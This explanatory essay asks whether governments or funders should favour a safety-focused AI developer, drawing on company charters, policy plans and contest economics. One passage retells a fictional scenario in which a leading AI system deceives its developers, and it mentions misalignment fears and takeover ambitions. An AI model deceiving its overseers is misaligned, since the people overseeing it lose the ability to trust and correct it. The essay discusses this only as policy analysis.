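# Giving a safety-focused AI developer a head start over its rivals

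## What it means to favour one AI developer, and who has proposed it

Giving a safety-focused artificial intelligence (AI) developer a head start means giving it help that its competitors do not get. A party such as a government, a philanthropic funder or an owner of scarce chips chooses the company it believes to be most careful and offers it, for example, cheap computing power, a large contract or lighter regulation. Supporters hope that the company will get so far ahead that its rivals stop trying to overtake it, and that it will use the extra time to make its systems safe before making them more powerful.

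The idea has no settled name or founding text. Parts of it appear in a company charter, in scenarios about the near future, and in essays by people close to the AI companies. Most of these writers argue for some parts and assume the rest.

Some of the vocabulary comes from economics. The designer is the party that grants the advantage, because it sets the terms on which others compete. The favoured developer is the company that receives the advantage, and its rivals are the AI developers that do not. The lead is the distance, in time or capability, between the first developer and the next. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI systems. A head start, in the wide sense, is any advantage that one contestant gets and the others do not. Economists also use the phrase more strictly, for an amount that the designer adds to one contestant's performance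 before that contestant has spent anything. In the strict sense, subsidised compute is a cost advantage rather than a head start, because it lowers the price of each unit of effort.

### What the developers compete for

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They compete for customers, researchers and compute. Some also compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

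This is roughly what economists call a contest, in which every participant spends resources to win a prize and nobody recovers what it spent. The comparison is loose, because a company in second place still has products to sell. But companies do spend much of the money before they see any return. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), grants that buying huge amounts of compute while revenue is relatively small looks weird, and defends it by his belief in a future of universal prosperity.

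Being first may matter more in AI than in an ordinary market, because AI systems can do AI research. If each generation speeds up work on the next, a lead of a few months could grow over time. A developer that believes this will be reluctant to give up even a few weeks.

Safety work takes compute as well as time. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes forecasts and policy proposals about AI, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas for American regulation. It lists three main uses for a company's compute: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. A chip being used for one is unavailable for the others. Sometimes the safer system is also less capable. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the same organisation published in 2025, a fictional company replaces a system that speeds up AI research 70-fold with one that speeds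 it up only 20-fold but whose reasoning its staff can read. The figures are fictional, but they illustrate the safety-performance trade-off, which is the extent to which the resources or choices that make a system more capable make it less safe.

Safety and capability are only partly in conflict. OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that its best safety work has come from working with its most capable models. If so, a developer that falls far behind may also lose the means to study the dangers.

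Competition discourages developers from delaying a release for safety tests, because the developer bears the loss while everyone shares the benefit of any accident prevented. If a developer spends two more months testing while a rival is one month behind, it loses first place. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared a late-stage race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A developer with a secure lead could run the tests and still release first, which is the attraction of giving such a lead to a company that wants to delay.

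### The five claims behind the policy

The reasoning from the gift to the safer outcome runs through five claims.

1. The designer can recognise a careful developer. It has to tell real caution from good publicity, and to do so before the most dangerous systems exist.
2. The advantage produces a lead. Extra compute, money or permission has to turn into capability that rivals cannot match by raising more money, hiring away staff or copying.
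3. Rivals slow down. Economists call this the discouragement effect: a contestant spends less effort when its chance of winning becomes small.
4. The favoured developer spends the lead on safety. It could also spend it on market share, or on a longer lead.
5. The designer can later withdraw the advantage. The danger is entrenchment, the process by which a temporary advantage becomes hard for rivals or the state to undo.

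The policy will work as its supporters intend only if all these claims hold. A designer who thought each claim 80 per cent likely, given that the earlier ones held, should put the chance that all of them hold at about one in three.

If the designer misjudges the company and the rest of the mechanism works, a careless developer gets a long lead over discouraged rivals, which is probably worse than having no policy. If the company is careful but its rivals speed up, it may have to use its whole advantage just to stay in front.

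A careful developer may also look much like a careless one from outside. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, published by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sets out a plan for Magma, a fictional company that tries to minimise extreme risks. Its first heuristic is that Magma should scale its AI capabilities aggressively until AI has sped up AI software research by a meaningful factor, for example more than threefold. During that period, most of Magma's safety resources go to preparation: raising awareness of the risks, getting ready to use AI systems for safety research, and building extreme security. A government watching Magma would see a company racing like the rest and promising to behave differently later. Recognising a careful developer (claim 1) therefore depends heavily on how it will use its lead (claim 4), which nobody can yet observe.

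### Policies that resemble it

Under nationalisation, the state takes over AI development. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) analyses a scenario in which the US government centralises AGI development under its direct control. The priorities it identifies for such a project include continuously checking whether the project is on course to control systems more intelligent than humans, and keeping the flexibility to turn away from rapid development if it is not. A state that runs the project can give orders instead of relying on a private company to use its lead well, but the state itself might not be careful.

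In a single merged project, the leading companies instead pool their staff and compute under private or mixed control. Rivals inside the country stop competing with each other, so the approach does not depend on a discouragement effect. However, it concentrates power more, which is critics' main objection to such projects.

A government could also support safety research without choosing a developer to favour, by paying for the research wherever it happens or requiring it of every developer. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring it. Each frontier company would have to devote a minimum share of its compute, perhaps 5 per cent at first and 25 per cent later, to safety research, and publish the results and code with limited exceptions. Companies could instead donate the compute to outside safety nonprofits. Such a rule would increase the amount of safety work without anyone having to judge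 which company should lead. It may not be perfectly neutral, since a company that already does a lot of safety research would find it easier to comply.

Favouring one developer differs from all of these in that its rivals stay in business, remain private and are free to respond. But the categories overlap. For example, a contract large enough to decide who leads may bring so much state control that it starts to resemble nationalisation.

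### OpenAI's promise to step aside

One AI developer, OpenAI, set out an early version of the idea in its Charter. It committed to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project was "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" and came close to building AGI first. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

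In this clause, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it. The clause does not name a project, but says the project must be careful and close to succeeding. This is explicit favouritism, and while other versions of the policy have to predict that rivals will slow down, here a rival promises to do so. The clause does nothing to create a lead, though, because it applies only if the other project already has one. OpenAI did not say who would decide whether a competitor was value-aligned. Presumably it would have decided for itself, at a moment when a great deal of money depended on the answer.

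OpenAI later described the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, alongside a cap on shareholders' returns. The principles that Altman published in April 2026 contain nothing like it. Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, and he opposes a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the Euronews article *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, Desmarais (2026) concluded that OpenAI will no longer step aside. This goes slightly beyond what the documents support, because Altman did not expressly repeal the clause and OpenAI still had the Charter on its website in June 2026. Even so, a government or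 competitor would be unwise to count on OpenAI stepping aside.

### Karnofsky's case for a careful developer

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, comes closest to arguing directly that outsiders should help a careful company. In 2023 he listed four kinds of measures against an AI catastrophe: alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), standards and monitoring, information security, and successful but careful AI developers.

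He thinks a company could do good without winning. If it is moderately competitive and much more concerned about alignment than its peers, it can earn money and spend it on alignment work. It can work out good practices in governance and security that other companies then copy, since they copy more readily than they experiment. It can give people who worry about alignment experience and standing that they later take elsewhere. It need not speed up the race much if it never releases anything more advanced than what others have already released, and none of this requires rivals to slow down.

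Only his more ambitious version includes the head-start argument. A company with a lead of several months could use huge numbers of the first roughly human-level AI systems for alignment research. If that failed, the same systems could produce strong demonstrations of the danger. He also thinks a small lead for cautious developers could compound into a large one.

Karnofsky's reservations are mostly about how to choose the company. He sees no failsafe way to decide how far to trust its leaders. Until AI systems are dangerous, careful and careless leaders alike can nearly always argue for moving fast and raising money now in order to do good later. He thinks the common opinion about which companies are better actors carries some information, but he still calls helping AI companies the trickiest measure on his list and the one with the most downside. He also disclosed that his wife is president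 and co-founder of Anthropic and holds equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, which is relevant when weighing his relative optimism.

His proposal is therefore a modest form of favouritism. The advantage would come mainly from people deciding where to work and whom to help. He does not name a company that should receive it or ask any government to favour one.

### The AI Futures Project's plans

The state has a role in a set of four plans that the AI Futures Project had been using internally. Nick Marsh set them out in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a December 2025 guest post on the organisation's blog, and noted that most of its employees tentatively agreed with him. Greenblatt (2025) attached rough amounts of time to a closely related list in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*.

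| Plan | Who acts, after Marsh | What safety work gets, after Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| A | The US, China and others slow development under an agreement that each can verify | About 10 years |
| B | The US government builds a national lead without a strong agreement and spends it on automated alignment research | 1 to 3 years |
| C | Companies somewhat concerned about alignment lead the race and gather compute to buy time, with limited government involvement | 2 to 9 months |
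| D | Companies race, the leader is unconcerned, and a handful of employees work on the risks | A small team with limited compute |

Plan B would use a lead to work on safety, but it favours a country rather than a company. The US government would coordinate with willing AGI projects and sabotage unwilling ones; Marsh's example of an unwilling project is Chinese. He mentions a law that would explicitly permit the federal government to consolidate compute to increase the American lead. Such a law could be used to favour one company, though Marsh does not say which company, if any, should get the chips. He does not recommend the law, and he is generally worried about such measures because they are escalatory and might make an agreement with China less likely.

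In Plan C, the companies gather compute and power for themselves, without grants from outside. The head-start policy adds such a grant. Giving compute to a company that takes alignment seriously would in effect be an attempt to move the world from Plan D to Plan C. Marsh does not propose this. He wants policies that lead towards Plans A and B, and thinks it extremely likely that, without government oversight, at least one company would rush towards a misaligned superintelligence. If he is right, having a careful company in the lead would not make all of its rivals slow down.

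These plans also require longer leads than seem to exist. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in raw capability. It estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, since much Chinese progress comes from distilling American models (training on their outputs) and from using American algorithms. A year is the bottom of Greenblatt's range for Plan B. The gaps among American companies may be smaller still. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), another scenario, notes that a few companies were competing for first place at the beginning of 2026, and it places two competitors one month behind the leader. A one-month lead is too short even for Plan C. The designer would have to create most of the lead, so the plan would depend more on whether compute or money can produce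 one.

### The pooling of compute in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* describes in detail a government giving one company its rivals' resources. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain, the fictional leading American developer, finds that its best system has been deceiving its staff. It shuts the system down and trains a weaker, more transparent one. Meanwhile, a Chinese developer called DeepCent narrows OpenBrain's lead.

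To protect what remains of the lead, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the US government powers over private industry. He effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the next five American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's AI-relevant compute from 20 to 50 per cent. This depends on the consent of the five companies' leaders, who bring no lawsuits and accept token payments. In return, they and much of their staff join OpenBrain, under a committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials.

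Very little of the five-claim chain applies here. The government chooses OpenBrain because it leads, and the heads of the other companies rate OpenBrain's safety record much lower than OpenBrain does. The American rivals have no chance to be discouraged, because the government closes their projects. DeepCent, the only competitor still free to respond, does not slow down. It suspects that its own model is misaligned, but it cannot pause without falling further behind, so it settles for an alignment method that it can apply quickly. By the month after the consolidation, DeepCent has caught up. OpenBrain then slowly regains a lead because it has five times DeepCent's compute. By February 2028 its best system speeds up AI research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent's. Meanwhile, some of the people in charge of the enlarged project daydream about taking over the world.

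The authors call the arrangement a form of soft nationalisation, and it resembles a merged project more than favouritism among competitors. The scenario is evidence only of what they found plausible. The AI Futures Project mentioned the instrument again in August 2026 as one way to affect the supply of compute, but did not include it among the four options it put forward.

### Aschenbrenner's "The Project"

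Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected something similar in a 2024 memo. He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 officials in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the United States needed a government-led AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. In the chapter "The Project", he imagined that the companies would have roughly the same relationship with the government as Boeing or Lockheed Martin has with the Defense Department, perhaps through a joint venture between AI developers, cloud providers and the government.

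Under Aschenbrenner's proposal, the government would supply authority and security to the leading American companies as a group. He argued that a healthy lead over China would let the US use some of that lead to work on safety, so he shares that part of the case for a head start. But he did not propose that the government pick the most careful American developer and favour it over the others. At most his text implies favouritism, because a government that hires contractors must choose them, and the companies left out would have to compete with a state-backed project.

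### Proposals of 2026

The prominent proposals of 2026 mostly favour having several developers at the frontier rather than one. In July the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a long scenario based on Plan A, in which decisive action by the American and Chinese governments holds back what would otherwise have happened in 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the project recommends a verified slowdown between the two countries, with superintelligence delayed to 2040 and several companies in several countries scaling up slowly. In the online discussion *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan says one of its merits is that more companies in more countries would have frontier AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, called an AI monopoly or oligopoly terrible in an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). He wanted other developers to catch up with the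 frontier, whereas someone designing a plan to back a single leader wants them to stop trying.

Proposals for domestic policy take a similar approach. IFP, a think tank in Washington, wants to shift resources from the riskiest automated AI research towards safety research and the wider use of existing systems, and does not single out a company to receive them. A companion post, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, lists criteria for a good intervention, including that it should not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage and should not concentrate power in a few companies. The first criterion reflects a concern also behind the head-start policy, that careful companies may lose ground. But protecting them from a disadvantage is a much weaker aim than giving them a head start, and the second criterion counts against giving them one.

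None of these texts names a favoured developer. Governments do treat developers differently, but for reasons other than safety. Desmarais reported that in February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for military use. The administration labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude. OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War on February 28. During the dispute, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reportedly warned that he could use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic hand over its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

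The tools for favouring one developer therefore already exist, and anyone who wants to use them for safety has to consider how else they could be used. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that the ideal regulation would limit the risk each company may take, as judged by outside assessors, but it concedes that a malicious government could abuse such a system more easily than it could abuse compute rules. Compute rules bind every frontier company equally, so a government cannot use them against one it dislikes. A risk assessment depends on the assessor's judgement, and nobody could prove that the judgement was biased. Picking the most careful developer requires the same kind of judgement.

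## How an advantage for one contestant discourages the others

A head start works as intended only if rivals slow down, and economists who study contests have worked out when that happens. In most of their models, an advantage for one contestant discourages the others, but the size of the effect varies widely. The same head start can make a rival drop out in a quarter of contests under one set of rules and leave its effort unchanged under another.

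A small example shows why. Two developers compete for a prize worth 1. Each unit of effort costs 1, neither developer recovers what it spends, and each chooses its effort without seeing the other's choice. The unit of money could be a million dollars or a hundred billion, since only the proportions matter.

The rule for picking the winner can take two forms. In an all-pay auction, the highest performer always wins. In a lottery contest, also called a Tullock contest after the economist Gordon Tullock, more effort raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. A developer that supplies 60 per cent of the total effort has a 60 per cent chance of winning.

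Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) point out in *The all-pay auction with complete information* that the lottery contest and the all-pay auction belong to one family. If each side's effort is raised to some power before the shares are computed, a higher power makes the larger effort win more reliably, and as the power grows without bound, the lottery contest becomes an all-pay auction. AI development probably lies between the two. It resembles the auction in that customers can switch quickly to a better model, but research is uncertain, and a developer can outspend everyone and still miss the important idea.

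### Two equal developers

In the all-pay auction, neither developer can keep to a predictable level of spending. If everyone knew that one developer would spend 0.6, the other would spend 0.61 and win, and the first would then prefer to spend either 0.62 or nothing. In an equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing only its own choice. Here, that means each developer must choose its spending at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely.

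A developer that spends 0.7 beats such an opponent 70 per cent of the time, so on average it wins 0.7 and pays 0.7. The same holds for any other amount up to 1, so it has no reason to prefer one amount to another. Each developer spends 0.5 on average, so together they spend the full value of the prize. This applies even if the companies don't choose their budgets at random, as long as neither can predict the other's.

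In the lottery contest, a developer that spends x against an opponent's y wins with probability x/(x + y). Additional effort raises that probability at the rate y/(x + y)², and the developer keeps adding effort until this rate falls to 1, the cost of a unit of effort. If the developers are equal, x = y, so the condition becomes 1/(4x) = 1 and each spends 0.25. Total effort is 0.5, half as much as in the auction, because spending slightly more than the opponent makes a developer only slightly more likely to win.

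### A head start when the best performance wins

Suppose one developer has a head start of h, strictly between 0 and 1. If it spends x, its performance is x + h, while its rival's performance equals what the rival spends. A rival that spends less than h wastes its money. The rival will not spend more than 1, because the prize is worth only 1, so the favoured developer never needs to spend more than 1 − h.

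Konrad (2002), in *Investment in the Absence of Property Rights*, solved a general version of this contest, in which an incumbent defends its position. In his solution, with a prize of 1, equal costs and a head start of h, each developer spends nothing with probability h. Otherwise, the rival's spending is equally likely to fall anywhere between h and 1, and the favoured developer's anywhere between 0 and 1 − h.

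Neither side can gain by changing its plan. The rival stays out with probability h and spends between h and h + x with probability x, so a favoured developer that spends x wins with probability h + x. After subtracting its spending, it keeps h on average, whatever x it chooses. A rival that spends y, with y above h, wins if the favoured developer spent less than y − h. This happens with probability h + (y − h) = y, so the rival breaks even on average, as it would by staying out.

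The averages follow directly:

- The rival enters with probability 1 − h and then spends (1 + h)/2 on average, so its average effort is (1 − h²)/2.
- The favoured developer spends a positive amount with probability 1 − h, and then (1 − h)/2 on average, so its average effort is (1 − h)²/2.
- The favoured developer's chance of winning equals what it keeps plus what it spends, which is h + (1 − h)²/2 = (1 + h²)/2.

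With a head start of 0.5, the favoured developer spends 0.125, the rival spends 0.375, and the favoured developer wins 62.5 per cent of the time. Total effort falls from 1 to 0.5. Most of that reduction comes from the favoured developer, which cuts its effort by three quarters, while the rival cuts its effort by one quarter. *Head Starts in Contests* (Siegel, 2011) shows that, for any number of prizes, contestants with larger head starts win at least as often as those with smaller ones and spend no more.

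The rival's average also combines two very different kinds of behaviour. Half the time it gives up, and otherwise it spends 0.75 on average, compared with 0.5 when there was no head start. It spends more in those cases because it has to pass the head start before its effort counts. A designer hoping for a calmer contest would get either no competitor or a more aggressive one.

A head start slightly raises the average of the better performance, from 0.67 without one to 0.71 with a head start of 0.5. For any level s above the head start h, the chance that both performances are below s is s², so the average of the better performance is (2 + h³)/3. With a head start of 0.5, the two developers together spend half as much, but the head start adds enough to the favored developer's performance to make up for this.

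### A lower price for effort

A designer can instead lower the favoured developer's cost of effort. Suppose each unit of effort costs that developer c, where c is between 0 and 1, and costs its rival 1. Baye and his co-authors show that halving a contestant's cost per unit has the same effect on behaviour as doubling the value it places on the prize. Their solution for contestants who value the prize differently, which they credit to Hillman and Riley, therefore covers this case too.

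In equilibrium, the favoured developer chooses its effort uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The rival stays out with probability 1 − c and otherwise does the same. If the favoured developer supplies effort x, it wins with probability (1 − c) + cx and spends cx, so its expected payoff is 1 − c whatever effort it chooses. A rival that supplies effort y wins with probability y and spends y, so it breaks even on average.

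The favoured developer's average effort therefore stays at 0.5, although it spends only c/2. The rival's average effort falls to c/2, and the favoured developer wins with probability 1 − c/2. If the favoured developer's effort costs half as much (c = 0.5), the rival's average effort is 0.25 and the favoured developer wins 75 per cent of the time. The rival stays out half the time, as it did with a head start of 0.5, but when it competes it spends only 0.5 on average, the same as in the equal contest. The better of the two performances averages 1/2 + c/6, which is 0.58 in this case, compared with 0.67 in the equal contest.

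A developer that finds effort easier than before does not exert more of it. Its effort has to be unpredictable in just the way that leaves the rival indifferent between competing and staying out, and that depends on how hard effort is for the rival, which has not changed. A strict head start already makes competing less attractive to the rival, so the favoured developer can keep the rival indifferent with less effort.

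The difference is clearest when both forms produce the same odds. A price of 0.75 and a head start of 0.5 each give the favoured developer a 62.5 per cent chance of winning. The rival's average effort is 0.375 in both cases, because it breaks even and so its average effort equals its chance of winning. But the favoured developer's average effort is 0.5 with the discount and 0.125 with the head start. A designer would therefore choose the head start to reduce total effort, or the discount to keep the favoured developer working.

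A fixed head start discourages a rival less when the prize is worth more. Konrad's equations imply that a rival facing a head start of 0.5 stays out half the time when the prize is worth 1, a quarter of the time when it is worth 2, and 5 per cent of the time when it is worth 10. With a discount, the probability of staying out is 1 − c whatever the prize is worth. If developers came to believe that AGI was far more valuable than they had thought, a one-off gift would discourage rivals much less, while a discount would discourage them as much as before.

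### When luck plays a part

In the lottery contest, a head start of h gives the favoured developer a winning probability of (x + h)/(x + h + y). Each side's stopping condition is the same as in the equal contest, except that the favoured developer's performance is now x + h, so both sides aim for a performance of 0.25. If h is no more than 0.25, the favoured developer spends 0.25 − h, its rival spends 0.25 as before, and each still has an even chance of winning.

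Up to that point, the head start discourages only the developer that receives it. A head start of 0.2 replaces 0.2 of effort that the developer would have made itself. *Optimal Favoritism in All-Pay Auctions and Lottery Contests* (Franke, Leininger and Wasser, 2016) describes the same mechanism in contests with many players, where favoured contestants use the head start in place of their own effort and the others are basically unaffected.

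Once the head start h exceeds 0.25, the favoured developer spends nothing because it has already cut its own effort to zero. The rival raises its spending y until h/(h + y)² = 1, so it spends √h − h. The favoured developer wins with probability h/√h = √h. With a head start of 0.5, the rival spends 0.207 and the favoured developer wins 70.7 per cent of the time. The odds have moved further than in the auction, but the rival has cut its effort by only 17 per cent. The rival stays out completely only if h reaches 1. Below that, its first small unit of effort raises its chance of winning at a rate of 1/h, which is more than the unit costs.

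With a discount, by contrast, the favoured developer pays c per unit of effort, so its stopping condition becomes y/(x + y)² = c, while the rival's is still x/(x + y)² = 1. Dividing the two gives y = cx, so the favoured developer supplies 1/(1 + c)² and the rival c/(1 + c)². At half price, these come to 0.444 and 0.222. The rival reduces its effort a little, but the favoured developer increases its own so much that total effort rises from 0.5 to 0.667.

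| Contest | Favoured developer's effort | Rival's effort | Total effort | Favoured developer wins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pay auction, equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | never |
| All-pay auction, head start of 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 62.5% | half the time |
| All-pay auction, half price | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 75% | half the time |
| Lottery contest, equal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 50% | never |
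| Lottery contest, head start of 0.5 | 0 | 0.207 | 0.207 | 70.7% | never |
| Lottery contest, half price | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.667 | 66.7% | never |

An advantage of this size reduces the rival's effort in every contest, but it doesn't always reduce total effort. The same half-price subsidy lowers total effort by a quarter in the auction and raises it by a third in the lottery contest. Whether cheaper inputs for one AI company would reduce total effort across the field therefore depends on how much luck there is in AI research.

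### Small advantages and determined rivals

Small advantages have little effect on a rival's effort. A head start of 0.1 leaves that effort unchanged in the lottery contest. In the auction, it reduces effort by only 1 per cent, from 0.5 to 0.495, because the reduction depends on the square of the head start. A 10 per cent discount reduces the rival's effort by 10 per cent in the auction and by less than 1 per cent in the lottery contest. A designer who tests the idea with a modest grant might therefore see no reaction from rivals, but this would be weak evidence of how they would react to a large one.

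Limits on funding could make the effect much stronger. The example assumes that a rival can raise as much as it wants to spend, and Konrad notes that his model also leaves out budget limits. A rival that could raise no more than 0.4 could never overcome a head start of 0.5 in the auction, so it would certainly drop out. The discouragement effect is therefore likely to be stronger against poorly funded developers than against those with rich backers.

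The example also assumes that each side knows how much the other wants to win. *Favoritism in Asymmetric Contests* (Kirkegaard 2009) drops this assumption and models an all-pay auction between two contestants, each of whom knows its own valuation of the prize or its own ability but not its opponent's. The paper distinguishes a strict head start from a handicap, which makes each unit of one contestant's effort count for less.

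A head start mainly affects who takes part, because opponents who place a low value on the prize stay out. It does not change how those who do enter perform relative to the favoured side, whereas a handicap does. In an AI race, a strict head start would therefore tend to remove the developers that care least about winning and leave the most determined ones. If the policy's designer fears those developers most, the policy would discourage the wrong companies.

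Kirkegaard also finds that a favoured contestant may respond by working harder. In the worked example, the contestant given a strict head start always relaxes, but that result depends partly on both sides knowing exactly what they face.

### Levelling the field or tilting it

Most of this research was written for contest designers who want more effort, such as employers running promotion contests or agencies awarding grants. The usual advice is to help the weaker side. In Siegel's model with two contestants and one prize, total spending equals the value of the prize minus the gap between the head starts. Total spending is highest, at the full value of the prize, when the designer closes the gap.

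Franke and colleagues show that in an all-pay auction with suitable rules for ties, a contest designer can combine head starts with weights on each contestant's effort so that the strongest contestant can win only by spending all that the prize is worth to it. This is in effect a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In lottery contests, they find that weights are more effective than head starts and that adding head starts to the best weights brings no further gain.

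Kirkegaard finds that when contestants are sufficiently unequal, an agency that wants more effort may do best to give the weaker side both a head start and a handicap. His example is a Canadian research council that gave 60 per cent of an applicant's score to past achievements and 40 per cent to the proposed research. Established scholars started ahead, but new scholars could have the weights reversed, which made a better proposal raise their scores by more.

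A contest designer who fears a race wants contestants to put in less effort, which by the same formulas means widening the gap between them. This is the economic case for concentrating help on one developer instead of spreading it among several, though whether less effort also makes systems safer depends on the trade-off between safety and performance.

The argument fails if the careful developer is behind. Suppose that in the all-pay auction a less careful rival is already ahead by 0.5, so that total effort is 0.5. A gift of 0.5 to the careful developer would cancel the rival's lead and double total effort to 1. Total effort would fall below its original level only if the gift were more than 1. A gift of less than 1 would improve the careful developer's chances but make the contest more intense than if the designer had done nothing.

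This matters because a developer that spends heavily on safety may well be behind for that reason. Helping it could still be worthwhile if the aim is to change who wins. But the designer could not count on the help to discourage the others and slow them down, at least until it was large enough to turn the developer's deficit into a substantial lead.

### More rivals and more prizes

In *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, Naudé and Dimitri (2018) model AGI development as a winner-takes-all, all-pay contest and conclude that only the most competitive teams would take part. In such a contest, an advantage for one developer would further reduce the already small number of competitors.

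The theory gives a designer little help in predicting which rivals would give up. When one strong contestant faces several equal ones, Baye and his co-authors find a continuum of equilibria. In the version where effort costs the strong contestant a fraction c of what it costs its rivals, the probability that every rival stays out is 1 − c, however many rivals there are. If c is one half and there are two identical rivals, one might never enter while the other competes, or each might stay out about 71 per cent of the time. Total effort is 0.75 in the first case and about 0.72 in the second.

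A prize for second place also weakens the effect. Siegel studies three contestants who compete for two equal prizes from different starting positions. If the leader is far enough ahead, the other two sometimes compete for the prize the leader will not take, in what he calls a minor league. If the two strongest are closer together, the weakest tends either to spend nothing or to aim for the top. Second place is worth something in AI too, so some of the favoured developer's rivals would probably keep spending even if they had given up on first place.

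### Races that unfold over time

In the examples so far, both sides choose their effort once, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers watch each other and respond, which can make even a tiny advantage decisive. Suppose the favoured developer sees its rival's effort before choosing its own. With any head start, it can beat any effort the rival would sensibly make and still profit. The rival knows this and makes no effort, so the favoured developer doesn't need to make any either. Konrad reaches this result for an incumbent with both a head start and cheaper effort.

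Similar reasoning applies to patent races, in which companies spend money over time to be the first to make a discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) showed that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can preempt its rivals, meaning they do not seriously compete.

In a simple race, two developers must each complete ten stages of research, and one is already a stage ahead. Either can pay extra to work at double speed. If the follower speeds up and the leader notices at once, the leader can do the same and keep its lead. The leader has at least as much reason to pay, because it is closer to the prize. The follower would bear the cost of the race and still come second, so it drops out at the start, and the leader can go back to the pace it would have chosen alone.

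Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it were the only player, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage of the race, if at all. This is close to the ideal outcome for supporters of a head start, because the leading developer can choose its own pace when no rival is chasing it. It is also the strongest argument for giving a small, early advantage, which has almost no effect when the contestants choose only once.

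The result depends on whether the follower can leapfrog, or overtake the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues measure who is behind by the expected time remaining until discovery, so a developer that has done less work can still move ahead by finding a faster method. A follower can also overtake a leader that is slow to learn of its progress. In the ten-stage race, suppose that normal speed is one stage a month, and that the follower doubles its speed but the leader learns of this only after two months. By then the follower has completed four more stages and the leader two, which takes the follower from one stage behind to one stage ahead. Followers that expect such chances have a reason to stay in the race.

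Followers also stay in the race when the results of research are uncertain. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), Harris and Vickers added chance to the technology and found that the leader makes greater efforts than the follower, and that efforts increase as the gap narrows. The leader in this model does not relax, unlike one given a strict head start in a one-off contest. If the follower could still catch up, a lead would therefore do little to calm the race, which would intensify each time the follower came closer.

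Secrecy protects a head start by making the favoured developer's work harder to copy. But if rivals can also hide their progress, the favoured developer cannot respond in time when one of them speeds up, so rivals have more reason to try to catch up.

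## When a subsidy to one developer makes the race safer

Less effort from rivals does not by itself make AI systems safer. A developer that falls behind can cut its budget, but it can also keep spending and skip its safety tests. Several researchers have therefore modelled races in which developers choose between safety and speed. In most of these models, a very large lead makes a disaster less likely, but it is much less clear whether a small lead does.

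### How a lead lets a team be careful

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a simple race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losing teams' systems do no harm.

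Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it does not mind who wins.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, e is 0.5, and the leader is 0.2 ahead. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − 0.2, and its chance of success is then roughly s − 0.2. If it accepts second place, it gets half the value of the leader's success, or 0.5s. The two options are equally good when s is 0.4. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would do better by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety equals the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1 when the gap is e or more.

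This is a clear formal argument for a head start. In the example, each extra 0.1 of capability for the leader raises the chance of a safe outcome by 20 percentage points, until the gap reaches 0.5 and the leader takes every precaution. A developer with a head start takes more care here because safety is what it sacrifices under pressure, whereas in the all-pay auction it spends less.

But the gift has to go to the leader. A gift of 0.2 to the follower would close the gap and reduce the winner's safety from 0.4 to zero. As in the all-pay auction, a gift to the follower would improve on doing nothing only if it were more than twice the gap. All teams in this model have the same preferences, and the leader is careful only because its lead allows it to be. A designer who believed the model would therefore help whichever company was ahead rather than look for the most responsible one.

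Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with e = 1 and capabilities equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50 per cent chance of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, and 67 per cent if both teams know them all. A head start can discourage rivals only if they can see it, so a designer would have to give up the lower risk that comes with ignorance.

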